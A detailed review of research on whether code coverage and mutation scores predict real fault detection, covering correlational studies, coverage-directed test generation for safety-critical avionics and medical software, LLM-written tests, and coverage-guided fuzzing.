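Both of the 2014 studies of coverage relied on mutants, so their results matter only if killing mutants correlates with finding real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 faults that the developers of five Java programs had found and fixed. For each fault, they prepared pairs of test suites that differed only by one test that exposed the fault. Some faults had more than one such test, so there were 480 pairs.

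Adding the exposing test raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs but raised statement coverage in only 46%. A team that watched only statement coverage would therefore have seen no gain from the exposing test in more than half the pairs. Mutation score rose in 59% of the pairs where coverage stayed the same, though the exposing test killed only two extra mutants on average.

For 27% of the faults, none of the tests that exposed the fault killed any new mutant. Better mutation tools could produce matching mutants for some of these, but 17% of all the faults had no counterpart among the mutants a tool could reasonably generate, so a suite could have a perfect mutation score and still miss them. In most of that 17%, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and some were fixed only by deleting code.

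Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 suites with automatic tools and correlated each suite's mutation score with whether it detected the fault. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly higher than for statement coverage.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, reached a more negative conclusion using 231 faults from the same collection, called Defects4J. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites at each of several sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was moderate to strong when they ignored suite size, but weak or negligible when they held it fixed. Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size, which is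 puzzling if the correlation is so weak.

### Why fixing the size weakens the correlation

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve both disputes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The team included researchers from three of the four conflicting papers, but nobody from Papadakis's group.

Chen and colleagues dispute that size is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose a developer writes a test to cover a new branch, and the test finds a fault. The suite grows by one test only because the developer wanted to cover the branch. Comparing only suites of equal size would then hide part of coverage's effect and lower the correlation, so a lower correlation does not show that size is a confounder. They add that nobody sets out to write exactly 300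 tests, and that the number is partly a matter of style, since a developer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

This is a good argument about how people write tests, but it does not apply to the sampling experiments, where the researchers chose the size first. Both coverage and fault detection depended on that size, so it was a common cause. Joda Time's fall to zero comes from random samples of its tests, so it does not show what coverage contributes when developers choose which tests to write.

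Papadakis and colleagues' correlations have a further problem, because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, namely whether a suite detects one particular fault. Such a correlation usually cannot reach 1. Suppose that mutation scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after rescaling. In the best possible case, a suite detects the fault exactly when its score exceeds some cut-off c. If a proportion p of suites detect it, the outcome has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Its covariance with the score is φ(c), the height of the normal curve at c. The highest possible correlation is therefore

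r_max = φ(c) / √(p(1−p)).

This is 0.80 if half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 if 10% or 90% do, and 0.27 if 1% or 99% do.

Random suites drawn from a large pool quickly reach such lopsided proportions. If K tests in a pool of N detect a fault, a random suite of n tests misses it with probability of about (1 − n/N)^K. For one fault in Closure Compiler, K is 23 and N is 6,068. The table combines these two formulas with the correlations that Chen and colleagues observed.

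| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Suites that detect the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three-quarters, from 0.45 to 0.12, but at every size it is a little over half of the maximum. By the usual rules of thumb, a researcher would call 0.12 negligible, even though mutation score is about as informative there as at 0.45.

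The limit is only approximate, because real scores are not exactly normal. For a fault in another program, which only one test in the pool detects, the observed correlation at a size of 5% was 0.57, above the formula's limit of 0.47. For this fault, the correlation was also higher at each of these four fixed sizes than when size varied, which is the opposite of what a confounder would produce.

None of this explains Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, because they correlated coverage with the share of mutants each suite detected, not with a yes-or-no outcome. A more likely explanation is that random suites of equal size from one program have such similar coverage that chance differences between tests mostly determine how the suites rank.

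### Choosing and discarding tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic comparison, for the case where a team needs a smaller, faster subset of its tests. For each of the 231 faults, they picked developers' tests at random and kept each one only if it covered something new, until the subset covered everything the full suite did. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the subsets with random ones of the same size.

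On average, the subsets selected by coverage were more likely to detect the fault. They also did at least as well as equally large subsets selected to kill mutants, until coverage was complete. After that, coverage gave no further guidance, and the best method was to add tests that killed new mutants. The benefit from coverage is the most direct answer to the worry about size, because it appeared in suites that were equally large. It also makes Papadakis and colleagues' finding less puzzling, since selecting on a score can work well even where the correlation at fixed size looks negligible.

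The same data show that a team that stops at full coverage can miss faults that more tests would catch. Each full suite detected its fault. When Chen and colleagues cut the suites down to subsets with the same coverage, the chance of detecting the fault fell substantially, while most suites cut down by mutation score could still detect it. The tests discarded in the coverage-based cut were redundant only in that they ran no new code, like the test for a recoverable error in Google's example.

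Chen and colleagues propose a measure called probabilistic coupling to estimate such losses without simulation. The coupling between a fault and a test goal, such as running a certain line or killing a certain mutant, is the probability that a test which meets the goal also detects the fault. They then take the highest coupling across all goals, because a suite that meets every goal must include a test that meets the most strongly coupled one.

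Suppose the programmer forgot `or member` in the delivery-fee function, and the pool contains four tests: orders of 60 and 20, each from a member and from a non-member. Only the order of 20 from a member exposes the fault. It is one of two tests that take the false branch, so the coupling for that branch is 0.5. Neither of the tests that take the true branch exposes the fault, so the coupling there is 0. The highest coupling, 0.5, matches the chance that a subset selected for branch coverage will catch this fault. Across the 231 faults, the highest coupling came close to the simulated detection rates, although it ignores that one test can meet several goals.

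### Tests that nobody wrote for the score

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that teams should not use coverage as a quality target, and that tools which generate tests to maximise it may be taking the wrong approach. Their data cannot settle either point, because they made their suites by randomly sampling tests that developers had written for many reasons, and so built none of the suites to raise coverage. A weak correlation among such suites does not show that writing tests for code that no test has run is useless.

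A strong correlation does not show that a coverage target would work. Gopinath and colleagues' regression line implies that a project going from 40% to 80% coverage would raise its mutation score from about 35% to 70%. That forecast is reasonable if the new tests check results as carefully as those in projects already at 80%, but the score will rise far less if the team reaches 80% by adding calls without assertions.

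Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to optimisation, because they selected tests for their coverage. But they chose among tests that developers had already written, with the assertions intact. Their result therefore supports only the use of coverage to choose among existing tests.

The origin of the tests seems to matter even when nobody is trying to raise coverage. Gopinath and colleagues repeated their analysis with suites from Randoop, which builds random sequences of calls and extends the ones that run without errors. For these suites, τ between statement coverage and mutation score was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the developers' own suites.

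Just and colleagues optimised some of their generated suites with EvoSuite, a tool that evolves tests towards a chosen goal. Suites evolved for branch coverage had about 20 tests on average, and 21% of them detected the real fault. Suites evolved to kill mutants had about 170 tests, and 24% detected it. Randoop's suites averaged almost 7,000 tests, but only 18% detected the fault. These figures show that a much larger suite is not necessarily better at detecting faults, but isolating the effect of aiming for coverage requires controlled experiments. The figures also favour the tools, because Just and colleagues generated every suite from the repaired program, so the assertions recorded the correct behaviour.

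### A replication with tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, revisited the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues with tests written by large language models. They asked 11 models to write unit tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a repaired version. Two models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 settings, which together produced more than 100,000 tests. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

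When the models worked from the repaired code, Zhao and colleagues found that average branch coverage correlated strongly with the share of faults detected across the 13 settings (r = 0.86), and average statement coverage moderately (r = 0.62). But within a single model, the correlations were typically below 0.2.

With only 13 points, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation across models are wide and overlap (0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage, 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage), so the study does not establish that branch coverage is the better guide. The correlation could also arise just because models that are good at programming tend to do well on both coverage and fault detection. Each model wrote only one suite per version of a method, so Zhao and colleagues had to compare random groups of 100 methods. The low values within a model therefore do not show whether a suite with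 higher coverage would find more faults in the same method.

The number of tests in a suite correlated only weakly with mutation score and fault detection. The strong result for branch coverage held when Zhao and colleagues kept five or ten tests from each suite. They suggest that a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, whereas the researchers set the suite size in the earlier experiments. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that the role of size depends on how the suites are created.

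Zhao and colleagues then gave the models the faulty code instead, as when a tester is looking for a bug that already exists. The correlation between coverage and fault detection became weak in every comparison, including the one across models. In one example, a method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned false for two such copies of "abc". A model wrote a test that expected true when given the repaired code, but one that expected false when given the faulty code. The second test runs the faulty line and counts towards coverage, but it would fail only after somebody fixed the bug.

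## Controlled experiments: tests generated to reach coverage

To measure how aiming for coverage affects a test suite, a researcher needs two suites of equal size for the same program, one generated to reach a coverage target and one generated without it. Random tests are a natural baseline because they use no information about the program and so should be easy to beat. A group based mainly at the University of Minnesota ran a series of these comparisons on safety-critical software. Certification rules for aircraft require high coverage, so engineers in that field have a strong reason to automate test generation.

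### Generating tests with a model checker

The group generated its tests with a model checker, a tool that searches every state a finite program can reach for violations of a given property. To get a test for a branch, the tester asks the tool to check the property that the branch never runs. The model checker either proves this or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes the branch run, which becomes the test. Repeating this for every branch gives the highest branch coverage any suite could reach.

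Each program in these experiments runs in a loop. In each step, it reads its inputs, computes its outputs and stores some values for later steps. A test is a sequence of one or more steps.

In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?* (2004), Heimdahl, George and Weber generated test suites to meet three coverage criteria on a near-production model from an aircraft's flight guidance system. They seeded 100 faults, based on the kinds that developers had removed from earlier versions. Random tests found more of the faults. The generated tests averaged only 1.0 to 1.13 steps and reached the required coverage while exercising little of the model's logic. But the researchers gave both methods the same amount of time, which favours random testing because random tests take almost no time to generate.

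To remove any advantage of size, Staats, Gay, Whalen and Heimdahl in 2012 compared random test suites with equally large suites generated to reach branch coverage or MC/DC. They used four avionics systems and a NASA example. Gay, Staats and colleagues report in *Moving the Goalposts* that the random suites did about as well as the generated ones and often better.

### Coverage as a target and as a filter

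*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment by the same four researchers. They tested seven programs: two parts of a cockpit display manager, the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system, software for docking a space shuttle, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. They made 250 mutants of each program and generated test suites for four criteria: condition coverage, decision coverage, MC/DC and a stricter version called Observable MC/DC. Condition coverage requires each condition to be both true and false at some point during testing, and decision coverage requires the same of each whole true-or-false expression.

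The model checker produces one test per requirement, so many of its tests are redundant. Gay and colleagues went through them in random order and kept only those that covered something new. They repeated this 50 times for each program and criterion so that the result would not depend on one suite that happened to be unusually good or bad.

They also generated a pool of 1,000 random tests per program, each 2 to 10 steps long, with a random value for every input at every step. They filtered this pool by coverage in the same way. For each generated or filtered suite, they drew a plain random suite with the same total number of steps.

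Gay and colleagues judged every suite with two oracles. The output-only oracle compares the program's outputs with the correct ones, which is what most testers do. The maximum oracle also checks every internal variable, which is usually too much work because someone has to specify the correct value for each.

The table shows the median percentage of mutants detected when the criterion was MC/DC and the oracle checked only outputs. Each random column is for random suites of the same size as the suites in the column to its left.

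| Program | Generated for MC/DC | Random | Random, filtered by MC/DC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
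| Infusion alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On the four avionics programs, the generated suites detected 6 to 19 percentage points fewer mutants than random suites of the same size. Random suites also detected more mutants on all four programs when the target was condition or decision coverage. The largest relative gap was in the first part of the cockpit display, where suites generated for decision coverage detected 13.1% of mutants and random suites detected 32.2%.

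Using coverage as a filter had the opposite effect on these programs. Random tests selected for MC/DC detected 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more mutants than other random tests, although the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. This fits the common advice to measure coverage only after creating the tests.

The filtered and generated suites for the avionics programs had almost the same MC/DC coverage, so coverage cannot explain why the filtered suites did better against their random baselines. The main difference was how the tests were produced. This illustrates the causal mechanism behind Goodhart's law. Among tests produced in the same way, coverage was a modest sign of quality, but generating tests to reach coverage removed some of what made the random tests useful.

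### How a test can run a fault and hide it

A coverage criterion specifies which code must run and, in some cases, with which values, but not how the test reaches that code or what happens afterwards. Gay and colleagues found that the model checker tended to take the shortest route to the required code. It set the few inputs that mattered, left the rest at false or 0, and ended the test once it had met the requirement. A fault in the code could then produce a wrong internal value that never reached an output.

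Masking occurs when one value in a calculation prevents another from affecting the result. Suppose an infusion pump should run only if there is drug in the reservoir and the line is clear, but the programmer types `or` instead of `and`:

```
ready = has_drug or line_clear    # should be "and"
run = ready and button
```

The four tests below satisfy MC/DC on both lines.

| `has_drug` | `line_clear` | `button` | `ready` | Correct `ready` | `run` | Correct `run` |
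|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true | true | true | true |

In the top two tests `ready` is wrong, but nobody has pressed the button, so `run` is false either way. With an oracle that checks only `run`, all four tests pass, even though the pump can start with an empty reservoir. Pressing the button in either of those two tests would expose the fault. But the button doesn't affect MC/DC for the line that computes `ready`, so a generator can leave it at its default.

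Errors can also take time to appear. If the program stores a wrong value but doesn't use it until three steps later, a one-step test ends too soon to reveal the error.

The results from the two oracles support this explanation. For vertical flight guidance, the suites generated for MC/DC detected every mutant with the maximum oracle, while random suites detected 96.4%. With the output-only oracle, the generated suites detected 59.3% and the random suites detected 78.2%. The generated tests were slightly better at triggering faults but much worse at carrying the errors through to an output. On the other three avionics programs, the random suites led by 6 to 17 points with the output-only oracle and by 0 to 9 points with the maximum oracle, so masking and short tests seem to account for much, but not all, of the gap.

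### Programs that random tests barely explore

On the docking software and the two pump programs, generated suites detected far more mutants than random ones, whichever criterion they targeted. On the docking software, random suites detected 2.0% of mutants with the output-only oracle and 19.4% with the maximum oracle, while suites generated for MC/DC detected 23.3% and 72.3%. On each pump program, the MC/DC suites detected nearly three times as many mutants as random suites did with the output-only oracle.

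Gay and colleagues attribute the reversal to the programs' structure. The avionics programs have many closely connected states, and random inputs soon reach most of them. Large parts of the docking and pump programs run only after specific events occur in a specific order. Suppose a program enters its next phase only when ten true-or-false inputs all have the right values. A random step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting them correctly, and three random steps have about a 1 in a billion chance of advancing the program three phases. A model checker avoids this problem by computing the necessary inputs.

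Coverage differed in the same way, with generated suites meeting 92% of the MC/DC requirements for the docking software and random tests meeting 49%. The random tests' low coverage also explains why filtering by coverage achieved little on these three programs, since a filter cannot select tests that the pool does not contain.

The four-to-three count of programs does not show how often each method would do better on other programs, because Gay and colleagues chose the docking system for its different structure. A suite can also beat random tests on programs like these and still miss most mutants. Suites generated for condition coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC did not detect more than 40.5% of mutants through the outputs on any of the three.

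Later work on ordinary Java code was more favourable to coverage as a target. *Choosing the fitness function for the job* (2019) used a search procedure to generate test suites for eight targets and evaluated them on 597 real faults from Defects4J. The strongest indicators of an effective suite were high coverage of the code under test and a high score on the criterion the search had targeted. Branch coverage was the most effective of the eight targets. *Exploring the Interaction of Code Coverage and Non-Coverage Objectives* (Fontes, Gay and Feldt, 2025) describes coverage as the strongest predictor of fault discovery in that earlier work, but adds that the correlation was only moderate.

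This is compatible with the avionics results. A search can fail to reach much of the code in a Java program, so coverage distinguishes suites that could have found the fault from those that could not. In the avionics experiment, both kinds of suite came close to full coverage, so coverage could not distinguish between them. The Java study's ranking of its targets against one another also does not show whether suites generated for branch coverage would beat random suites of the same size.

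### Ten real faults in an infusion pump

The two pump programs came with real faults that their developers later corrected, seven in the infusion manager and three in the alarms. Gay and colleagues generated new suites from the faulty versions, as a tester unaware of the faults would have to. They could not tell which fault caused a test to fail, so they reported the share of tests that failed.

For the infusion manager with the output-only oracle, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. The result for mutants of the same program was the opposite. With the maximum oracle, 46.0% of the generated tests failed, compared with 34.4% of the random tests, which suggests that the generated tests triggered the faults but ended before the errors reached an output. Many of the real faults were also omissions, which coverage does not measure. For example,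 the infusion manager could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

However, the share of failing tests is a poor guide to how many faults a suite finds, since one failing test is enough to alert a tester. Longer tests are also more likely to fail simply because they have more steps. If every step had a 5% chance of revealing an error, 5% of one-step tests would fail, compared with about 26% of six-step tests. The generated tests were one or two steps long, while the random ones had up to ten steps.

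In the alarms program, over 90% of random tests failed, but mostly because of one fault that made the program ignore any alarm condition present at start-up. The results from the real faults therefore support the point about short tests, but do not show that the generated suites missed more faults.

### Rewriting a program to make MC/DC easier

MC/DC would have exposed the fault in the pump example if the programmer had put the same logic on one line:

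```
run = (has_drug or line_clear) and button
```

Each condition must now affect `run` itself. `has_drug` can do this only when the line is blocked and someone has pressed the button, so the suite must include a test with those conditions and drug in the reservoir. In that test, the pump runs when it should not, so the test fails. The two versions behave identically, but the intermediate variable `ready` makes MC/DC easier to satisfy and less informative.

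The example follows one by Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (2008). They measured the effect on six realistic avionics programs and two toy examples. They generated suites that achieved the highest possible MC/DC on versions of the programs with many intermediate variables, then ran the same suites on equivalent versions in which they had folded most of these variables into longer expressions.

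On the folded avionics programs, the suites achieved between 13.6% and 88.3% of the possible coverage, averaging 70.5%. For the program with the lowest figure, 23 tests had been enough on the split version, but the folded version needed 463. Results for the toy examples barely changed because their logic was too simple, so an experiment on toy programs alone would not have revealed the problem.

Folding also revealed that many conditions in one flight guidance model could never influence the expressions that used them, even though they looked meaningful by themselves. Tests could meet 91.2% of the MC/DC requirements on the split version of the model but only 41.9% on the folded one.

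Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured how splitting or folding expressions affects fault detection in four avionics programs. For the first part of the cockpit display, the suites generated on the split version had a median of 27 tests and detected 1.5% of mutants when only the outputs were checked. The suites generated on the folded version had 450 tests and detected 67.8%. On the other three programs, folding raised detection by 4 to 34 percentage points.

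The study did not match the suites by size, so some of the gain comes from having more tests. With the maximum oracle, the split versions did slightly better than the folded ones because they have more internal variables to check. For example, the first part of the cockpit display has 576 variables when split and 28 when folded.

A company that wants to save money could therefore split its expressions and meet the same certification requirement with far fewer tests. A programmer who splits them only to make the code readable weakens the measure just as much. Some design tools weaken it by default, because they measure MC/DC separately for every "and" or "or" in a diagram. Gay, Rajan and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on a folded version, even if the developers keep the split one for other purposes. Suites generated on the folded versions achieved at least 99.3% of the possible coverage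 on the split ones.

### Observable MC/DC

In 2013 Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, tried to repair the measure itself. Observable MC/DC keeps the requirements of MC/DC and adds that each condition's effect must reach a variable that the oracle checks. Let P(t) be the output of program P on test t, and let P[v/c](t) be the output when someone forces condition c to take the value v and leaves the rest of the program alone. For every condition c, the suite must contain

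- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[true/c](t), and
- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[false/c](t).

In the pump test, the reservoir contains drug, the line is blocked and the button is not pressed. Forcing `has_drug` to false changes `ready` but leaves `run` false, so the test does not count towards coverage of `has_drug`. If the button is pressed, the same change turns `run` from true to false, and the test does count.

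Checking this directly would mean running a modified program for every condition and value. Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition and follow it through the calculation, dropping the tag if another value masks the condition. A test counts when a tag reaches an output. This method can count too many tests, because if a program sets its output to 0 whether a condition is true or false, the condition's tag still reaches the output.

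Whalen and colleagues compared the two criteria on the four avionics programs and a microwave oven controller, all written with many intermediate variables. When only the outputs were checked, suites generated for Observable MC/DC detected 91% to 98% of mutants, while those for MC/DC detected 3% to 77%. Larger suites do not explain the whole improvement. For lateral flight guidance, the Observable MC/DC suites had a median of 47 tests and detected 95% of mutants, while the MC/DC suites had a median of 51 and detected 55%. Folding the expressions changed detection rates for Observable MC/DC by at most 3 percentage points, but raised those for MC/DC by 14 to 79.

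In the seven-program experiment, suites generated for Observable MC/DC detected more mutants through the outputs than random suites of equal size on every program. They detected 97.5% against 77.4% on vertical flight guidance, and 58.3% against 15.4% on the pump alarms. The team had designed the criterion after seeing MC/DC perform badly on the same avionics programs, so success on those was expected. The docking and pump programs are a more independent test.

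However, tests for Observable MC/DC are harder to generate, and there are often more of them. The first part of the cockpit display needed 236 tests instead of 26. More requirements also become impossible to meet, because some conditions can never affect an output. In the microwave controller, tests could meet 98.9% of the requirements for MC/DC but only 68.9% for Observable MC/DC. A model checker can prove that the remaining requirements are impossible to meet, but a team that generates tests in another way would have to justify each gap itself.

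The criterion also performed poorly in some cases. On the docking software, the generated suites met only 51% of the requirements and missed almost three-quarters of the mutants. On the real faults in the pump alarms, 40.4% of the generated tests failed, compared with 94.4% of the random ones. Gay and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the start-up fault, because the input combinations the criterion requires rarely include an alarm condition in the first step. The model checker could also meet only 72% of the requirements on the faulty version.

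Another approach is to keep a simple criterion and give the generator additional goals. Fontes and colleagues used EvoSuite to combine branch coverage with one or more other goals: triggering many exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), producing varied outputs, or making the program run for a long time. A count of exceptions gives a search little guidance until it triggers one, while branch coverage leads it into new code where exceptions may occur. The combined searches lost no coverage and detected more faults than searches with a single target. The benefits were often smaller than earlier research had suggested, and the combined searches produced larger test suites, which may explain part of the improvement.

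## Fuzzing: coverage as both guide and score

A fuzzer tests other software by feeding it vast numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers use coverage to decide which inputs to develop further. Researchers also use coverage as a score, ranking fuzzers by how much code they reach.

Coverage has a better practical record as a guide for fuzzing than in any other case where people have made it a target. According to SecurityWeek, Google says that OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software, has helped find and verify fixes for more than 10,000 security bugs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) call coverage guidance the key to fuzzers' recent success and argue that bugs are too rare to guide a search by themselves.

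### How coverage guides the search

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a collection of sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an input from the collection.
2. Mutate it, for example by changing, inserting or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record which edges it takes. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another, so edge coverage is close to branch coverage.
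4. If the program crashes, report the input.
5. If the program took an edge that no earlier input had reached, add the input to the collection. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose a program crashes only on inputs that begin with the letters FUZZ, and checks them one at a time:

```
if data[0] == "F":
    if data[1] == "U":
        if data[2] == "Z":
            if data[3] == "Z":
                crash()
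```

A random four-byte input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. Suppose a fuzzer instead starts from AAAA and changes one random byte to a random value on each run. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first letter right, and when it does, the program takes a new edge and the fuzzer keeps the input. From there it only has to find the second letter, and so on. If it always works from its latest discovery, it needs about 4,100 runs on average. It would lose this advantage if the program compared all four letters in one step, because an input with three correct letters would take no new edge.

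*Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, a set of experiments on the design of the influential fuzzer AFL, supports the rule in step 5. Novelty was still the best criterion for deciding which inputs were interesting enough to keep, and using only a numerical fitness score did not help.

Two features protect fuzzing from problems that affected other coverage-directed tests. First, the oracle is a crash, so nobody can raise coverage by leaving out assertions. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that inserts checks for errors such as writing outside a block of memory. Second, a fuzzer treats new coverage as a reason to keep testing, whereas the model checker in the avionics experiments ended each test as soon as it met its requirement. The fuzzer uses every input in its collection as the starting point for many more runs and looks for crashes in all of them.

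### Ranking fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

When fuzzers find no bugs, researchers often compare them by coverage. To test whether this gives the same result as counting bugs, Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 open-source C programs using FuzzBench, Google's platform for such comparisons. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time. They did not decide in advance which bugs to look for. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic grouping and then manual checks reduced to 235 distinct bugs. The main analysis covers the 17 programs in which at least three fuzzers found a bug.

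The rank correlation between branches covered and bugs found, measured over the course of each campaign, averaged 0.91. Both counts can only rise during a campaign, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

The ranking of the fuzzers is more informative. When Böhme and colleagues ranked them on each program by average branch coverage and again by average number of bugs, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.50. In pairwise comparisons where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 11% of programs. When only the difference in coverage had to be significant, this happened on 23%. The second figure is more relevant to a researcher who has only coverage results, and it was still 18% under the strictest significance threshold.

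One reason is that coverage saturates early. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers covered most of the branches they would ever reach, partly because the seeds already exercised much of the code. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues in which random testing found more than half of the bugs in the last two-thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. A fuzzer can also reach faulty code without triggering the fault.

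Bug counts have problems of their own. To save money, researchers often collect old bugs and see which fuzzers rediscover them, but this favours the fuzzers that originally found those bugs. Several old bugs put into one version of a program can mask each other. Researchers may also tune their fuzzer to the bugs in the benchmark without realising it. Böhme and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both coverage and bug counts, and developing a fuzzer on different programs from the ones in the final evaluation.

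Even the coverage score is harder to measure than it seems. *Fuzzing* (2022) reports that the ranking of fuzzers by coverage changes with program size and the choice of seeds. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) found issues in every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis.

### How far bug rankings agree with each other

A correlation of 0.50 could mean that coverage is a poor guide to bugs, or that the bug ranking is unreliable. Böhme returned to this question with a new team in *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used the earlier data for nine fuzzers and 16 FuzzBench programs. The team also ran eight fuzzers on 18 test setups from Magma, a benchmark whose makers reinserted 138 known bugs into nine programs.

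Madadi and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They ranked the fuzzers by coverage on both halves, by bug counts on both halves, and by coverage on one half and bug counts on the other.

| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
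| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on eight programs predicts which fuzzer will find the most bugs in the other eight better than bug counts on the first eight do. On Magma, which has more reliable bug rankings, coverage and bug counts are equally good predictors.

Coverage rankings can agree with each other without being right, since ranking the fuzzers alphabetically would give perfect agreement. The better evidence is the correlation between coverage and bug rankings in the bottom row, which is close to the highest value the noise allows. If noise in the two halves is independent, this correlation should be at most about the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities. For Magma, the limit is √(0.78 × 0.60), or 0.69, and the observed value is 0.61. For FuzzBench, they are 0.56 and 0.63. These figures are rough, since an estimate can exceed the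 limit by chance with only nine fuzzers, but they suggest that coverage and bug rankings would agree closely if researchers could average over many more programs.

This only partly explains the earlier result. Much of the noise in the split-half experiment comes from the choice of programs, because a fuzzer can excel on one and do badly on another. On FuzzBench, the bug ranking on one program had a correlation of just 0.07 with the ranking on another. But Böhme and colleagues compared coverage and bugs on the same program, so differences between programs cannot explain the disagreement they found. The scarcity of bugs may explain some of it. Even two measures of bug finding from the same campaigns, the number of bugs and the time to the first bug, had a rank correlation of only 0.67. Coverage therefore seems reasonable for choosing a fuzzer for general use, but less reliable for choosing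 one for a particular program.

Ranking fuzzers by coverage also takes much less fuzzing time than ranking them by bugs found. On FuzzBench, Madadi and colleagues found that the coverage ranking after one hour had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking after 23 hours. Bug rankings took 21 hours to reach the same correlation.

### Inputs that coverage guidance throws away

A fuzzer that keeps inputs only for new coverage will discard some that could have led to a bug. Consider a program that locks an account after 20 failed logins:

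```
for attempt in attempts:
    if not correct(attempt):
        account.failures = account.failures + 1
        if account.failures == 20:
            lock(account)    # contains a bug
```

The first input with a failed login takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it. An input with two failed logins brings the program closer to the bug but takes the same edges, so the fuzzer discards it. The next mutation again starts from one failure, and a single mutation is unlikely to add the other 19 failures. Some fuzzers also record roughly how often each edge runs, which would help here, but *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* found that plain edge coverage often gave better results.

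*Novelty Not Found* (2025), by Schiller and colleagues, calls this effect input shadowing, where an input that arrived earlier prevents the fuzzer from keeping a later one that covers the same code. Which inputs arrive first is partly luck. Schiller and colleagues observed that separate runs on the same program exercised its blocks of code with different frequencies, even when the runs covered much the same code. Their remedy is to restart the fuzzer periodically so that other inputs can arrive first. Across 15 programs, restarts increased average coverage and helped the fuzzers find more bugs and trigger them more reliably. Discarding progress can increase coverage because the fuzzer greedily takes the next available gain, and a collection that covers the most code today may be a poor starting point for reaching the rest.

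Restarting changes which inputs survive, but the fuzzer still selects them only by the edges they take. *StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) also tracks what the program writes to memory, and keeps an input if it causes a new kind of value to appear at one of the places where the program stores data. In the login program, every increase in `account.failures` would count as new, so the fuzzer could reach 20 one failure at a time. To avoid keeping too many inputs, StorFuzz simplifies the values, concentrates on data that the program retains for a long time, ignores constants and tries to skip pointers (addresses of other data).

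Weiß and colleagues tested StorFuzz where coverage-guided fuzzing had stopped making progress. They started from inputs produced by months of fuzzing with OSS-Fuzz, followed by a run of LibAFL, a modern fuzzer. StorFuzz reached significantly more code than both LibAFL and an earlier data-guided fuzzer on 11 of 23 FuzzBench programs, and did equally well on the other 12. It also found 50 new bugs, some of them 14 years old, in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing, including the media player VLC and the programming language PHP.

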